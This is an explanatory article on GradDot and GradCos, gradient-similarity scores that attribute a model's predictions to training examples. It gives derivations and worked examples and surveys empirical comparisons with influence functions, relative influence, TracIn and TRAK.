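# Attributing predictions to training examples by gradient similarity (GradDot and GradCos)

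## The two scores and the idea of similarity behind them

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its relevance to a chosen output of a trained model. Someone who finds an odd prediction can sort the training set by this score and check the top examples for problems such as wrong labels or a pattern the model should not have learned. GradDot and GradCos are two of the simplest such scores. Both compare the gradients of a training example and the example under study, using a single trained model, and neither needs retraining or second derivatives. Researchers use them on their own and as baselines for methods that need more computation, such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example.

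A supervised example $z$ pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on that example, and training lowers its average over the training set. The per-example loss gradient $g$ is the vector of derivatives of that loss with respect to all the parameters. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a training step moves the parameters a little the opposite way. In a language model, the loss is typically the cross-entropy of the answer's tokens, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes $g$ as the update that the example would contribute during instruction tuning.

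With $g_{\text{test}}$ for the example under study and $g_{\text{train}}$ for a training example, the two scores are

$$\text{GradDot} = g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad \text{GradCos} = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_{\text{train}}\|}$$

GradDot has no fixed range, while GradCos lies between −1 and 1 because it divides by the gradients' lengths and so depends only on the angle between them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats the raw gradient and the gradient scaled to length one as two representations of the same example. Each score is then a dot product, and only the vectors differ. For large models, people often project the gradients to fewer dimensions first, as *ARIA* (2026) does when computing both scores for music models.

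The training example has a label, but the test example may not. Even if it does, a user who wants an explanation is asking about the class the model predicted, which may be wrong. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the predicted class as the label when computing the gradient of the loss for the test input. A positive score then means that the training example supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct, and a negative score means that it opposes the prediction. If the true label is used instead, a positive score means that the training example helps the model classify the test input correctly. The two choices can give opposite signs when the model misclassifies the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a common source of negative scores, in which the model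 treats the two inputs as similar but the training example has a different label.

### One extra gradient step

Suppose someone takes the trained model and runs one more step of gradient descent on a single training example, with a small step size $\eta$. The parameters move to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{train}}$. To first order, the test loss changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

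$$\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta') \;\approx\; \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta) + g_{\text{test}}\cdot(\theta'-\theta) \;=\; \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}$$

So the test loss falls by about $\eta$ times GradDot, or rises if GradDot is negative.

We can check this by hand with a two-parameter model. Its output is $\theta \cdot x$ with $\theta = (1,0)$, and its loss is half the squared error. The training example is $x=(1,1)$ with label 3, and the test example is $x=(1,0)$ with label 2. The model outputs 1 for both. For this loss the gradient is the residual (output minus label) times the input, which gives $-2\times(1,1) = (-2,-2)$ for the training example and $-1\times(1,0) = (-1,0)$ for the test example. GradDot is 2. The gradients have lengths 2.83 and 1, so GradCos is 0.71.

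With $\eta = 0.01$, the step moves the parameters to $(1.02,\,0.02)$. The output on the test input rises from 1 to 1.02, and the test loss drops from 0.5 to 0.4802. This is a fall of 0.0198, compared with the 0.02 predicted by the formula. The gap comes from the curvature of the loss, which a first-order estimate leaves out, and it shrinks with the square of the step size.

GradCos has a similar reading. If every training example gets a step of the same length in parameter space, however large or small its gradient, then the fall in test loss is proportional to GradCos. There is a third option, which Bacha and George derive: choose the step so that it lowers the training example's own loss by a fixed small amount. The fall in test loss is then that amount times

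$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|^2}$$

This version is asymmetric because swapping the two examples changes the denominator. In the worked example it equals 2/8, or 0.25. This matches the effect of the step, which cut the training loss by 0.0792, from 2 to 1.9208, and the test loss by a quarter of that amount.

All three scores describe the effect of one more step of plain gradient descent from the final parameters. None of them accounts for the path that training actually took, and a model trained without the example could differ from the current one in ways that a single step does not capture.

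### Similarity from the network's side

Papers that use the two scores usually cite *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared at a conference in 2019. That paper began with a puzzle about label noise rather than with the problem of attributing predictions to data.

The group wanted to line up satellite photographs with cadastral maps, which mark the outlines of buildings. Such maps are plentiful but often badly misaligned with the photographs, so the training labels were wrong. The group trained a network on them anyway, used it to re-align the training maps, and trained again, for three rounds. The median error, measured against maps aligned by hand, dropped from 18 pixels to 3.5, about as low as the ambiguities of the task allow. To test whether this was because part of the training data had been well aligned from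 the start, the group added more noise to the labels and retrained. The results were about as good.

They favoured averaging as the explanation. If the same input appears $n$ times with $n$ independently noisy labels, a network trained on squared error does best by outputting the mean label, and the noise in that mean is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Real datasets seldom repeat an input exactly, but they contain many similar inputs, so the size of the effect depends on how many training inputs are similar to a given one. This similarity has to be defined relative to the network. Comparing pixels doesn't measure it, because a small shift in an image changes many pixels and little else. Nor does comparing the network's outputs, since two inputs can get the same output for different reasons.

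Charpiat and colleagues settled on a question about training. If one more step changes the output at input $x$ by a small amount, how far does the output at another input $x'$ move? If the network can hardly change one without the other, the two inputs are similar. With $\nabla f(x)$ for the output gradient, meaning the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, the same first-order argument as above gives an asymmetric kernel (a function that scores pairs of inputs), and they add two symmetric ones:

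$$k^N(x,x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \qquad k^I(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') \qquad k^C(x,x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\nabla f(x')\|}$$

In the linear example, the output gradient is the input. The asymmetric kernel from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ is 1/2, so the training step that raised the training output by 0.04 raised the test output by 0.02. The kernel from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is 1. The cosine is 0.71 in both directions, even though the model gives both inputs the same output, which illustrates why equal outputs are a poor test of similarity.

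The converse does hold for a network with one real-valued output and an ordinary final layer that includes a bias, a constant that the layer adds. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, for such a network, a cosine of exactly 1 implies equal outputs. The derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the activations that feed into it, and the derivative with respect to its bias is 1 for every input. If two output gradients point the same way, their equal bias entries mean that they also have the same length, so the activations are equal and so are the outputs. The two-parameter model has no bias, and for it the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ have a cosine of 1 but outputs of 1 and 2. Adding a bias lowers their cosine to 0.95.

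For a network with several outputs, the kernel becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each output. Charpiat and colleagues normalise this matrix and average its diagonal to get a single number between −1 and 1.

They then applied the measure to the alignment network. The nearest neighbours of a suburban patch mostly showed the same kinds of buildings and vegetation, though some matches made little sense to a human. They also used the kernel to estimate the averaging effect. When training on squared error has converged, the residuals of all the training examples, weighted by their inner-product similarity to any one input, sum to zero. Each prediction therefore depends on a similarity-weighted average of labels, in which much of the noise cancels. They estimated that averaging cut the noise to about 2% of its original size, which is what 2,500 identical copies of each input would achieve.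 They estimated the remaining error at 4.4 pixels on average, close to the 3.5 they had measured. This is decent evidence, from one network on one task, that the kernel captures something real about how the label of one input affects predictions on others.

### Output gradients and loss gradients

Charpiat and colleagues deliberately left labels and the loss out of all three kernels. They objected to influence functions partly because these use the gradient of the loss, which makes the similarity depend on the training criterion as well as on the network. They thought this was a serious defect when labels are noisy, because once training has converged, the remaining loss gradient at the output is mostly label noise that the network could not fit, and it points in random directions.

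GradDot and GradCos use the loss gradient all the same. Changing one label in the worked example shows what difference that makes. Give the training example the label −1 in place of 3 and leave everything else alone:

| Training label | Training loss gradient | GradDot | GradCos | Cosine of output gradients | Test loss after a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−2, −2) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.4802 |
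| −1 | (2, 2) | −2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5202 |

Both loss-based scores change sign, which is correct for attribution because training on the label −1 pushes the output down, away from the test label above it. The output similarity does not change, because the inputs and the network are the same as before.

For any model with a single output, the loss gradient is the output gradient times the slope of the loss at that output. GradCos therefore exactly equals the cosine between the two examples' output gradients, up to a sign set by the labels. If the model fits an example perfectly, the slope is zero, so GradDot is zero and GradCos is undefined. With several classes, the labels also affect the magnitude of GradCos. For a linear classifier with a softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, Hanawa and colleagues show that GradCos is the product of two cosines, one between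 the inputs and one between the residual vectors. A residual vector is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class.

The objection about noise matters more for some uses than for others. Charpiat and colleagues wanted to count an input's neighbours, so every similar input had to add to the count, and random signs would make the contributions cancel. They report that their cosine is very rarely negative in practice. Someone tracing a bad prediction needs to find wrong labels, and an output similarity cannot distinguish a helpful neighbour from a mislabelled one. The noise is also less of a problem in classification than in the regression task that prompted the objection. A residual vector's entry for the labelled class is never positive, so the vector's direction always carries the label, and a well-fitted example does not get a random sign.

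Later papers mostly ignore the distinction between output gradients and loss gradients. Hanawa and colleagues credit Charpiat and colleagues with both loss-gradient scores, which they call Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. Bacha and George credit them with the cosine score, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) credits them with both the dot-product and cosine forms of its gradient baseline. The credit is fair for the idea, since the step-by-step argument also applies to losses, but experimental results transfer less easily. In *Neural Random Projection*, Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev (2020) correctly describe the measure as a cosine of output gradients, but then cite the good results of Hanawa and colleagues as results for it, even though those tests used loss gradients.

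The cosine of gradients is also older than 2019, as Hanawa and colleagues point out. Perronnin, Liu and colleagues (2010) used gradients to search for images in *Large-Scale Image Retrieval with Compressed Fisher Vectors*. *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* (Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues, 2012) describes the method, which fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to local features from many images. It then represents each image by the gradient of the log-likelihood of its features, rescaled so that the dimensions are comparable. Scaling these vectors to length one makes their dot product a cosine and guarantees that a search with an image from the database returns that image first. Although this method has no labels or predictions to explain, the guarantee carries over to GradCos, which gives an exact copy of the test example the highest possible score of 1. GradDot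 can rank another example above the copy, as in the worked example, where a copy of the test example scores 1 and the training example, which has a longer gradient, scores 2.

### The Alibi implementation

Seldon's Python library Alibi Explain implements the scores in its `GradientSimilarity` class. Seldon's *Similarity*, the documentation page for the method, repeats the one-step derivation with losses in place of outputs and cites Charpiat and colleagues for it. The user can choose `grad_dot` (the default), `grad_cos` or `grad_asym_dot`. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.similarity.metrics*, the asymmetric form divides by the squared length of the training gradient, as in the derivation above, and both normalised forms include a constant of $10^{-7}$ for numerical stability.

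Label handling follows the convention of Hanawa and colleagues. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.similarity.grad*, a classification task without a test label uses the class that the model scores highest, while a regression task without one raises an error. Regression needs a label because using the prediction itself would make the squared error and its gradient zero, as in the two-parameter model, and every training example would then score zero.

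Each query returns all the scores in order, along with the five most similar and five least similar examples. The training gradients use the most computing resources, and each has as many entries as the model has parameters. The library can compute them once and store them, which takes a lot of memory, or recompute them for each query. It computes gradients one example at a time because TensorFlow and PyTorch sum the gradients within a batch. Seldon's own demonstrations save time by scoring only a random part of the training set. The documentation notes that the class will rank any examples the user supplies, whether or not the model was trained on them.

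## Do the scores pick examples that make sense as explanations?

A similarity-based explanation justifies a prediction with similar training examples, where similarity is computed from the model. If a model labels a photograph as a cat, the user sees the most similar training photographs of cats. Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 scores for choosing these examples, including GradDot and GradCos. They set three minimum requirements and measured how often each score met them, but did not show the explanations to people.

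The model randomisation test, borrowed from research on saliency maps, checks whether a score depends on what the model has learned. It ranks the training set twice for the same test input, once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings agree closely, the score depends little on what the model has learned.

The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the class the model predicted. A user who is told that an image is a cat because it resembles a dog will probably stop trusting the model, even if the prediction is right.

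The identical subclass test is harder. The experimenters merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model on the merged labels. For each test input that the model classifies correctly, the top-ranked training example must come from the same original class, although the model was not trained on the original labels. The test is meant to rule out explanations such as "this cat is an animal because it resembles this frog". Merging the classes at random keeps the test from favouring a score that suits one way of grouping them.

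Hanawa and colleagues ran these tests on two image datasets (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), two text datasets (TREC questions and AGNews articles) and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). The models were small, ranging from linear classifiers with fewer than 100 parameters to MobileNetV2, an image network with 2.2 million. Training sets had between 423 and 6,000 examples. Each experiment sampled 500 test inputs, and they repeated it ten times. The average success rates for some of the scores were:

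| Score | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCos | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| GradDot | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

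The hidden layers hold the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. Relative influence is a normalised influence function. GradCos had the best average on each of the last two tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for this kind of explanation. GradDot did much worse, but its results varied between models and datasets. It found an example of the right class only 30% of the time for a convolutional network that was 98% accurate on MNIST, but almost always for a linear classifier that was 35% accurate on CIFAR-10.

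### Why long gradients win

Because the test gradient is the same for every comparison, GradDot ranks each training example by its cosine times its gradient norm. Suppose $i$ is a good example to show and $j$ is a bad one. Hanawa and colleagues point out that $j$ is certain to beat $i$ if

$$\|g_i\| < \|g_j\|\,\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_j)$$

because the dot product for $i$ cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, however well its direction matches. An example with a very long gradient therefore needs a cosine only slightly above zero. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, few training examples had such long gradients, but GradDot and influence functions chose their top examples from among these few. The same images came up again and again for test images of different classes.

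A linear softmax classifier shows where the length comes from. It has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and it turns the scores $w_c \cdot x$ into probabilities. If $r$ is the residual vector (the probabilities, minus 1 at the labelled class), the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_c$ is $r_c\,x$. The whole gradient is a stack of these pieces, one per class, so for two examples

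$$g\cdot g' = \sum_c r_c\, r'_c\,(x\cdot x') = (r\cdot r')(x\cdot x')$$

The length of $g$ is $\|r\|\,\|x\|$, so dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients leaves $\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$, the product of two cosines mentioned earlier. A badly fitted example has a large residual and therefore a long gradient. GradCos discards that length and keeps the pattern of errors across the classes. Residuals with the same label never have opposite signs in any entry, so $\cos(r,r')$ can be negative only when the labels differ, which gives examples with the same label an advantage.

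Suppose a model sorts input vectors of length one into three classes, A, B and C. It gives the test input probabilities of 0.80, 0.02 and 0.18, so it predicts A, and the residual with A as the label is (−0.2, 0.02, 0.18). Two training examples both have an input cosine of 0.9 with the test input. One has label A, and the model fits it well. The other has label B, but the model gives it a 90% probability of being C.

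| Training example | Residual | Gradient norm | GradDot | GradCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A, well fitted | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.027 | 0.82 |
| Label B, badly fitted | (0.05, −0.95, 0.90) | 1.31 | 0.120 | 0.34 |

GradDot ranks B higher, and GradCos ranks A higher. The inequality holds, since 1.31 times 0.34 is 0.44, well above 0.12. With a gradient this short, an A example would score below B on GradDot even if its cosine were perfect.

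An example labelled B is a poor explanation for the prediction A, even though GradDot correctly describes the effect of an extra training step on that example. A step on the B example sharply lowers the score of class C, to which the model assigns 18% probability on the test input. The loss on the test input therefore falls faster than it would after an equal-sized step on the A example.

### Relative influence and other repairs

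*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) had already reported the same problem with influence functions. When influence functions picked the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they returned only 4,869 different examples in total. The model gave the correct labels of these examples an average probability of just 0.51. Another model classified surnames by language. To explain why it called "Vasyukov" Russian, influence functions chose Russian names that it had mistaken for Japanese, including "Tokovoi" and "Nasikan".

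Their remedy, relative influence, asks which training example could change the test loss most if reweighting it may change the model only by a fixed small amount. One version limits the movement of the parameters. The other limits the expected squared change in the loss, and gives

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt{g_{\text{train}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}}}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. For a fixed test example this ranks the training set by a cosine, computed after the inverse Hessian has rescaled the gradients. With relative influence, the number of different examples on CIFAR-10 rose to more than 26,000, with an average probability above 0.9. The explanations for "Vasyukov" became names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

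In practice, people add a multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian before inverting it, to keep the calculation stable. Bacha and George show that as this multiple grows, the curvature stops mattering, and the version of relative influence that limits parameter movement ranks training examples in the same order as GradCos.

Hanawa and colleagues also normalised the other gradient scores. On the class test, this raised the Fisher kernel, a relative of influence functions that uses the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian, from 0.20 to 0.93 for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network. It raised influence functions from 0.09 to 0.82 on the MNIST network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on the CIFAR-10 network. Long gradients cannot explain that last result, because normalising removes their effect. GradCos, which leaves out the curvature, scored 0.99 on the same network, so leaving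 it out improved the result there as well as saving computation.

### What normalising costs

Large gradients are a problem for explanations but useful for finding wrong labels. A common way to find mislabelled data is to score each training example against itself and inspect the highest scores. With GradDot, this score is the squared gradient norm, which tends to be large for examples the model cannot fit. With GradCos, every example scores 1, so it can do no better than guessing at this task, as *dattri* (2024) notes.

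Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, found a similar trade-off with a close relative of GradCos. Their score compares output gradients and divides by the length of the training gradient, which ranks the training set as a cosine of output gradients would. They reran the class and subclass tests and added one for mislabelled data, in which they changed some training labels and ranked the training set by total absolute score over all test inputs. A result of 1 means that the mislabelled examples all come first, and random ordering gives 0.5. The results for MNIST were:

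| Score | Same class | Same subclass | Finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised output gradients | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 |
| Influence functions (last layer only) | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 |

The normalised score put the mislabelled examples almost at the end of the list. The contrast was smaller on CIFAR-10, where influence functions reached 0.835 on the class test and a randomly projected form of the normalised score, which takes less compute, reached 0.276 on wrong labels. Cleaning a dataset and explaining a prediction to a customer probably call for different scores.

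### How much the tests prove

The class test favors GradCos because the loss gradient depends on the training label. A score that was 1 for every training example with the predicted label and 0 for the rest would always pass the test but explain nothing. Scores based on hidden layers don't use the training label, so their 0.87 or 0.89 is in some ways more impressive.

The subclass test addresses this objection. Hanawa and colleagues report that the cosine of the residuals, used alone, did no better than chance on this test. This is expected because, with two merged classes, every residual has the form $(-a, a)$ or $(a, -a)$, so the cosine is 1 for all examples with the same label and −1 for all others. Any success GradCos has on subclasses must therefore come from the rest of the gradient. The two-class loss depends only on the difference between the two class scores, so GradCos reduces,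 up to sign, to a cosine of output gradients, as it does for any model with a single output. The subclass test is therefore close to a direct test of the similarity that Charpiat and colleagues proposed.

On that test, GradCos is not clearly better than comparing hidden layers. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the cosine of all hidden layers found the right subclass 71% of the time and GradCos 54%. With the smaller convolutional network, the figures were 50% for hidden layers and 43% for GradCos. The averages in the first table don't show this, because linear classifiers have no hidden layers and so count only towards the average for GradCos. On the seven neural networks alone, GradCos averages 0.72 and the cosine of all hidden layers 0.74. For the network trained on the Segment table, even plain distance between the raw inputs beat GradCos, by 0.95 to 0.81.

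Hanawa and colleagues rejected the cosine of all hidden layers because it failed the randomisation test, but that failure came from particular datasets. Its rankings with trained and random models had a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment. On CIFAR-10, where it beat GradCos, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.09 for the convolutional network and 0.02 for MobileNetV2. GradDot and GradCos were more consistent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.04 for every dataset and model. This consistency is a good reason to choose GradCos as a default when nobody has checked the alternatives on the model at hand, but a weaker reason to prefer it on a model where the hidden-layer score passes the test.

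People often look at more than one example, and a stricter version of the tests requires all of the top ten to match. On the class test, GradCos still scored 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, against 0.15 for GradDot. On the subclass test, GradCos scored 0.86 for the MNIST network but 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 network. This gap may be partly due to the models. When Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden layers, the subclasses formed clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10, and a score that faithfully reflects the model cannot separate subclasses that the model barely separates. Yolcu and colleagues got 0.841 on the ordinary subclass test for CIFAR-10 with a larger network and the projected form of their score, so the low scores may not apply to other models.

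Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the chosen example affected the prediction. MNIST contains thousands of similar sevens, so a score can use what the model has learned to pick the one most like the test image, even when removing that seven from the training set would change nothing. Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions, which were less plausible, had a slightly larger average effect on the test loss than removing those chosen by relative influence, but the difference was within the margin of error.

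### Text classifiers and training pixels

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) made another early comparison, using text, in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model at the time, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GradCos ranked training examples much as relative influence did, and GradDot much as influence functions did. Normalising the gradients changed the rankings more than using the Hessian did. The unnormalised scores again returned the same high-loss examples for many different inputs.

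They also tested whether the scores could expose a known flaw in models trained on sentence pairs, which often predict that the second sentence follows from the first if the two share many words. When BERT made this error on a test pair, a useful explanation would be a training pair whose sentences also share many words. The average overlap in the top-ranked training pair was 0.55 for GradCos and for relative influence, 0.43 for GradDot and for influence functions, and 0.40 for randomly chosen pairs. Ranking by the cosine of BERT's last hidden layer, which needs no gradients, gave 0.56.

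Pezeshkpour and colleagues concluded that simple similarity competes well with gradient methods. For GradCos, their setup partly guaranteed this result. They computed gradients only for the final linear layer, so the softmax derivation applies with the last hidden layer as the input. Because their version of this task had two labels, GradCos was almost exactly the hidden-layer cosine multiplied by 1 or -1. The result therefore provides little evidence about GradCos computed over a whole network.

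Bacha and George later based a method called Training Feature Attribution on GradCos, because GradCos takes little compute and had met all three of the requirements set by Hanawa and colleagues. The method finds which parts of a training image matter for a prediction. It differentiates the GradCos score with respect to the image's pixels and produces a heat map of the pixels that would change the score most.

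To check the maps, they trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 images with the highest GradCos from the remaining 10%. They kept only the most important pixels of each image, filled in the rest with the dataset's average, and took one training step on the result. With 20% of the pixels kept, the test loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas with a random 20% kept, it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%. This supports using the maps to identify which pixels matter for one further training step, but not which pixels shaped the trained network, because the network had never trained on those images.

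Another of their experiments comes closer to answering that question because they planted the cause themselves, adding a red square to the corner of the sheep images in a training set of sheep and cows. The model learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the important parts of a test image, mostly highlighted the sheep, since the test image had no square. GradCos ranked training images of sheep with the square as the most influential, and the heat maps highlighted the square. In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, they varied the share of training dog images with a coloured patch from none to all. As the share grew, the model more often mistook patched ships for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch.

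## Do the scores predict what changing the training data would do?

A training example can look like a good explanation for a prediction without having affected it. Testing whether it had an effect requires changing the training data. Leave-one-out retraining deletes the example, trains a new model from scratch and compares its output with the original's. Further training starts from the finished model, continues once with the example and once without it, and compares the results. A separate question, which doesn't require changing the data, is how much the test loss fell during the original run at the steps that used the example.

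An example's contribution to the original training run can differ a lot from the effect of retraining without it when the training set contains near copies, like the similar sevens in MNIST. Each copy may have lowered the test loss when training reached it, even if deleting any one of them would change almost nothing. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use near copies to argue for measuring contributions to the original run. Someone deciding whether to delete a single file would still want to know the effect of retraining without it.

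### GradDot among the other formulas

Several better-known methods extend GradDot. In the table, $\theta_t$ is a checkpoint, $\eta_t$ is the step size at that point in training, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to an example's correct label.

| Method | Score for a training example |
|---|---|
| GradDot | $g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}$ |
| Influence function | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$ |
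| TracIn | $\sum_t \eta_t\; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)\cdot g_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$ |
| TRAK with one model | $\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_{\text{train}}\,(1-p_{\text{train}})$ |

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix turns an influence function into GradDot. TracIn (Garima and colleagues) sums GradDot over several checkpoints, weighting each by its step size, so GradDot at the last checkpoint is the last term of that sum without its weight.

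TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses $\phi$, the gradient of the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, randomly projected to fewer dimensions. The matrix $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for the whole training set. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the log-odds gradient times $-(1-p)$, so without the inverse matrix, and apart from the projection, the TRAK score is GradDot divided by $1-p_{\text{test}}$. That divisor is the same for every training example, so both scores rank the examples in the same order. The full method also averages over models trained on random subsets of the data and sometimes sets small scores to zero.

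A small regression shows what the inverse does. A linear model has two parameters and 104 training examples. In 100 of them the input is (1, 0), so the model outputs the first parameter. In the other 4 the input is (0, 1), so it outputs the second. Training on half the squared error sets each parameter to the mean label of its group. One example in each group has a label 1 above its group's mean. The test input is (1, 1), and its label is 1 above the model's output.

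| Example removed | GradDot | GradCos | With inverse Hessian | Fall in test output after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| One of the 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

GradDot and GradCos give the two examples equal scores, although removing one changes the output 33 times as much as removing the other. The inverse Hessian lowers an example's score when a lot of other data affects the same parameters. If the gradients overlap only partly, it reduces the contribution of the part they share. The remaining gap between 0.25 and 0.333 arises because an influence function estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight.

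GradCos is also limited because it treats every training step as equally long. An ordinary step changes the loss more when the training gradient is longer, so GradCos doesn't estimate the change in loss from an ordinary step.

### Contributions to the original run

TracIn starts from the fact that, if each training step uses one example, the changes in test loss at each step add up to the total change over training. Crediting each change to the example used at that step therefore divides up the whole total. Doing this exactly would require choosing the test example before training, so Garima and colleagues estimate the changes with the one-step formula and use a few checkpoints to represent the whole run. When they checked the formula on a small MNIST network, the estimated and actual changes at individual steps correlated strongly (0.978).

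The final model is a poor choice if only one checkpoint is used, because loss gradients are tiny once training has converged. GradDot uses only the final model, so it misses whatever has faded from the gradients by then. Garima and colleagues warn that using the final model alone could give noisy results. On MNIST, they found that scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step sum than scores from the last checkpoint did. Different checkpoints also exposed different errors. On CIFAR-10, scores from epoch 30 identified more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from epoch 150 identified more mislabelled trucks.

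Their main experiment was a search for wrong labels. They took 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave each the wrong label to which a model trained on clean data assigned the highest probability. They then trained a network on the result and ranked the images by each one's TracIn score with itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. All three methods used only the last layer.

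This experiment did not include GradDot or GradCos by name, so it doesn't show how much the extra checkpoints improved on GradDot. Finding wrong labels also doesn't show that a score can predict the effect of removing an example, though correcting the labels that TracIn found improved accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

### Further training from the final model

People who download a finished model usually have neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that these people should ask how sensitive the finished model is to each training example, and that further training is the right standard for judging the answer.

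GradDot follows from that standard if the parameters move only slightly. If we replace the training loss with a linear approximation around the final parameters and add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ on the parameter change $\Delta\theta$, further training amounts to one gradient step of size $\frac{1}{\lambda}$ on all the data. Leaving out an example removes its gradient from that step, so by the one-step formula the test loss rises by about GradDot divided by $\lambda$.

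Keeping the curvature of the loss in the same calculation gives an influence function with $H+\lambda I$ in place of $H$. As $\lambda$ grows, its ranking of training examples approaches GradDot's, and the ranking from relative influence approaches GradCos's. The derivation does not require the division by gradient lengths that GradCos uses.

Wei and colleagues then tested GradDot, GradCos and six other methods on six datasets, four of them tabular. They chose 100 training examples from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the other two. For each chosen example, they continued training the model without it at a tenth of the original learning rate and recorded the loss on test examples.

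A network that has not fully converged changes when training resumes, regardless of which examples are left out, so the researchers subtracted the average effect over all the omitted examples from each measured effect. The order of the data also matters, so they repeated every run with 100 random orders and averaged the results. For the text model alone, this took about 1,000 GPU-hours. For each test example, they then calculated the cosine between the list of measured effects and the list of scores. A value of 1 would mean that the scores were proportional to the effects.

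| Dataset | Model | Longest further training | Agreement with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and Energy (regression) | Small network | 500 epochs | GradDot does well early, then declines |
| FICO (credit) | Small network | 200 epochs | Both scores beat the influence functions |
| Folktables (income) | Small network | 25 epochs | Both lead early, but an influence function overtakes them |
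| CIFAR-10 (images) | ResNet-9 | 10 epochs | Low, with GradCos ahead of GradDot |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT | 1 epoch | Low, but GradDot is among the best methods |

GradDot generally beat GradCos, as the derivation predicts, and its early agreement was among the highest of any method. The agreement then fell as training continued and the parameters moved further from the point where the gradients had been correct. Agreement fell less for influence functions over longer training, but they never matched the best early results of the simpler scores. Increasing $\lambda$ in two of the influence-function methods, which makes them more like GradDot, improved their agreement.

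DataInf, one of the other methods, approximates an influence function by swapping the order of averaging and matrix inversion. Its scores usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with GradDot's, so the extra calculation made little difference here. Averaging the results of further training over different data orders brought them closer to every method's scores, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orders. The scores therefore describe the average effect better than the outcome of any single run.

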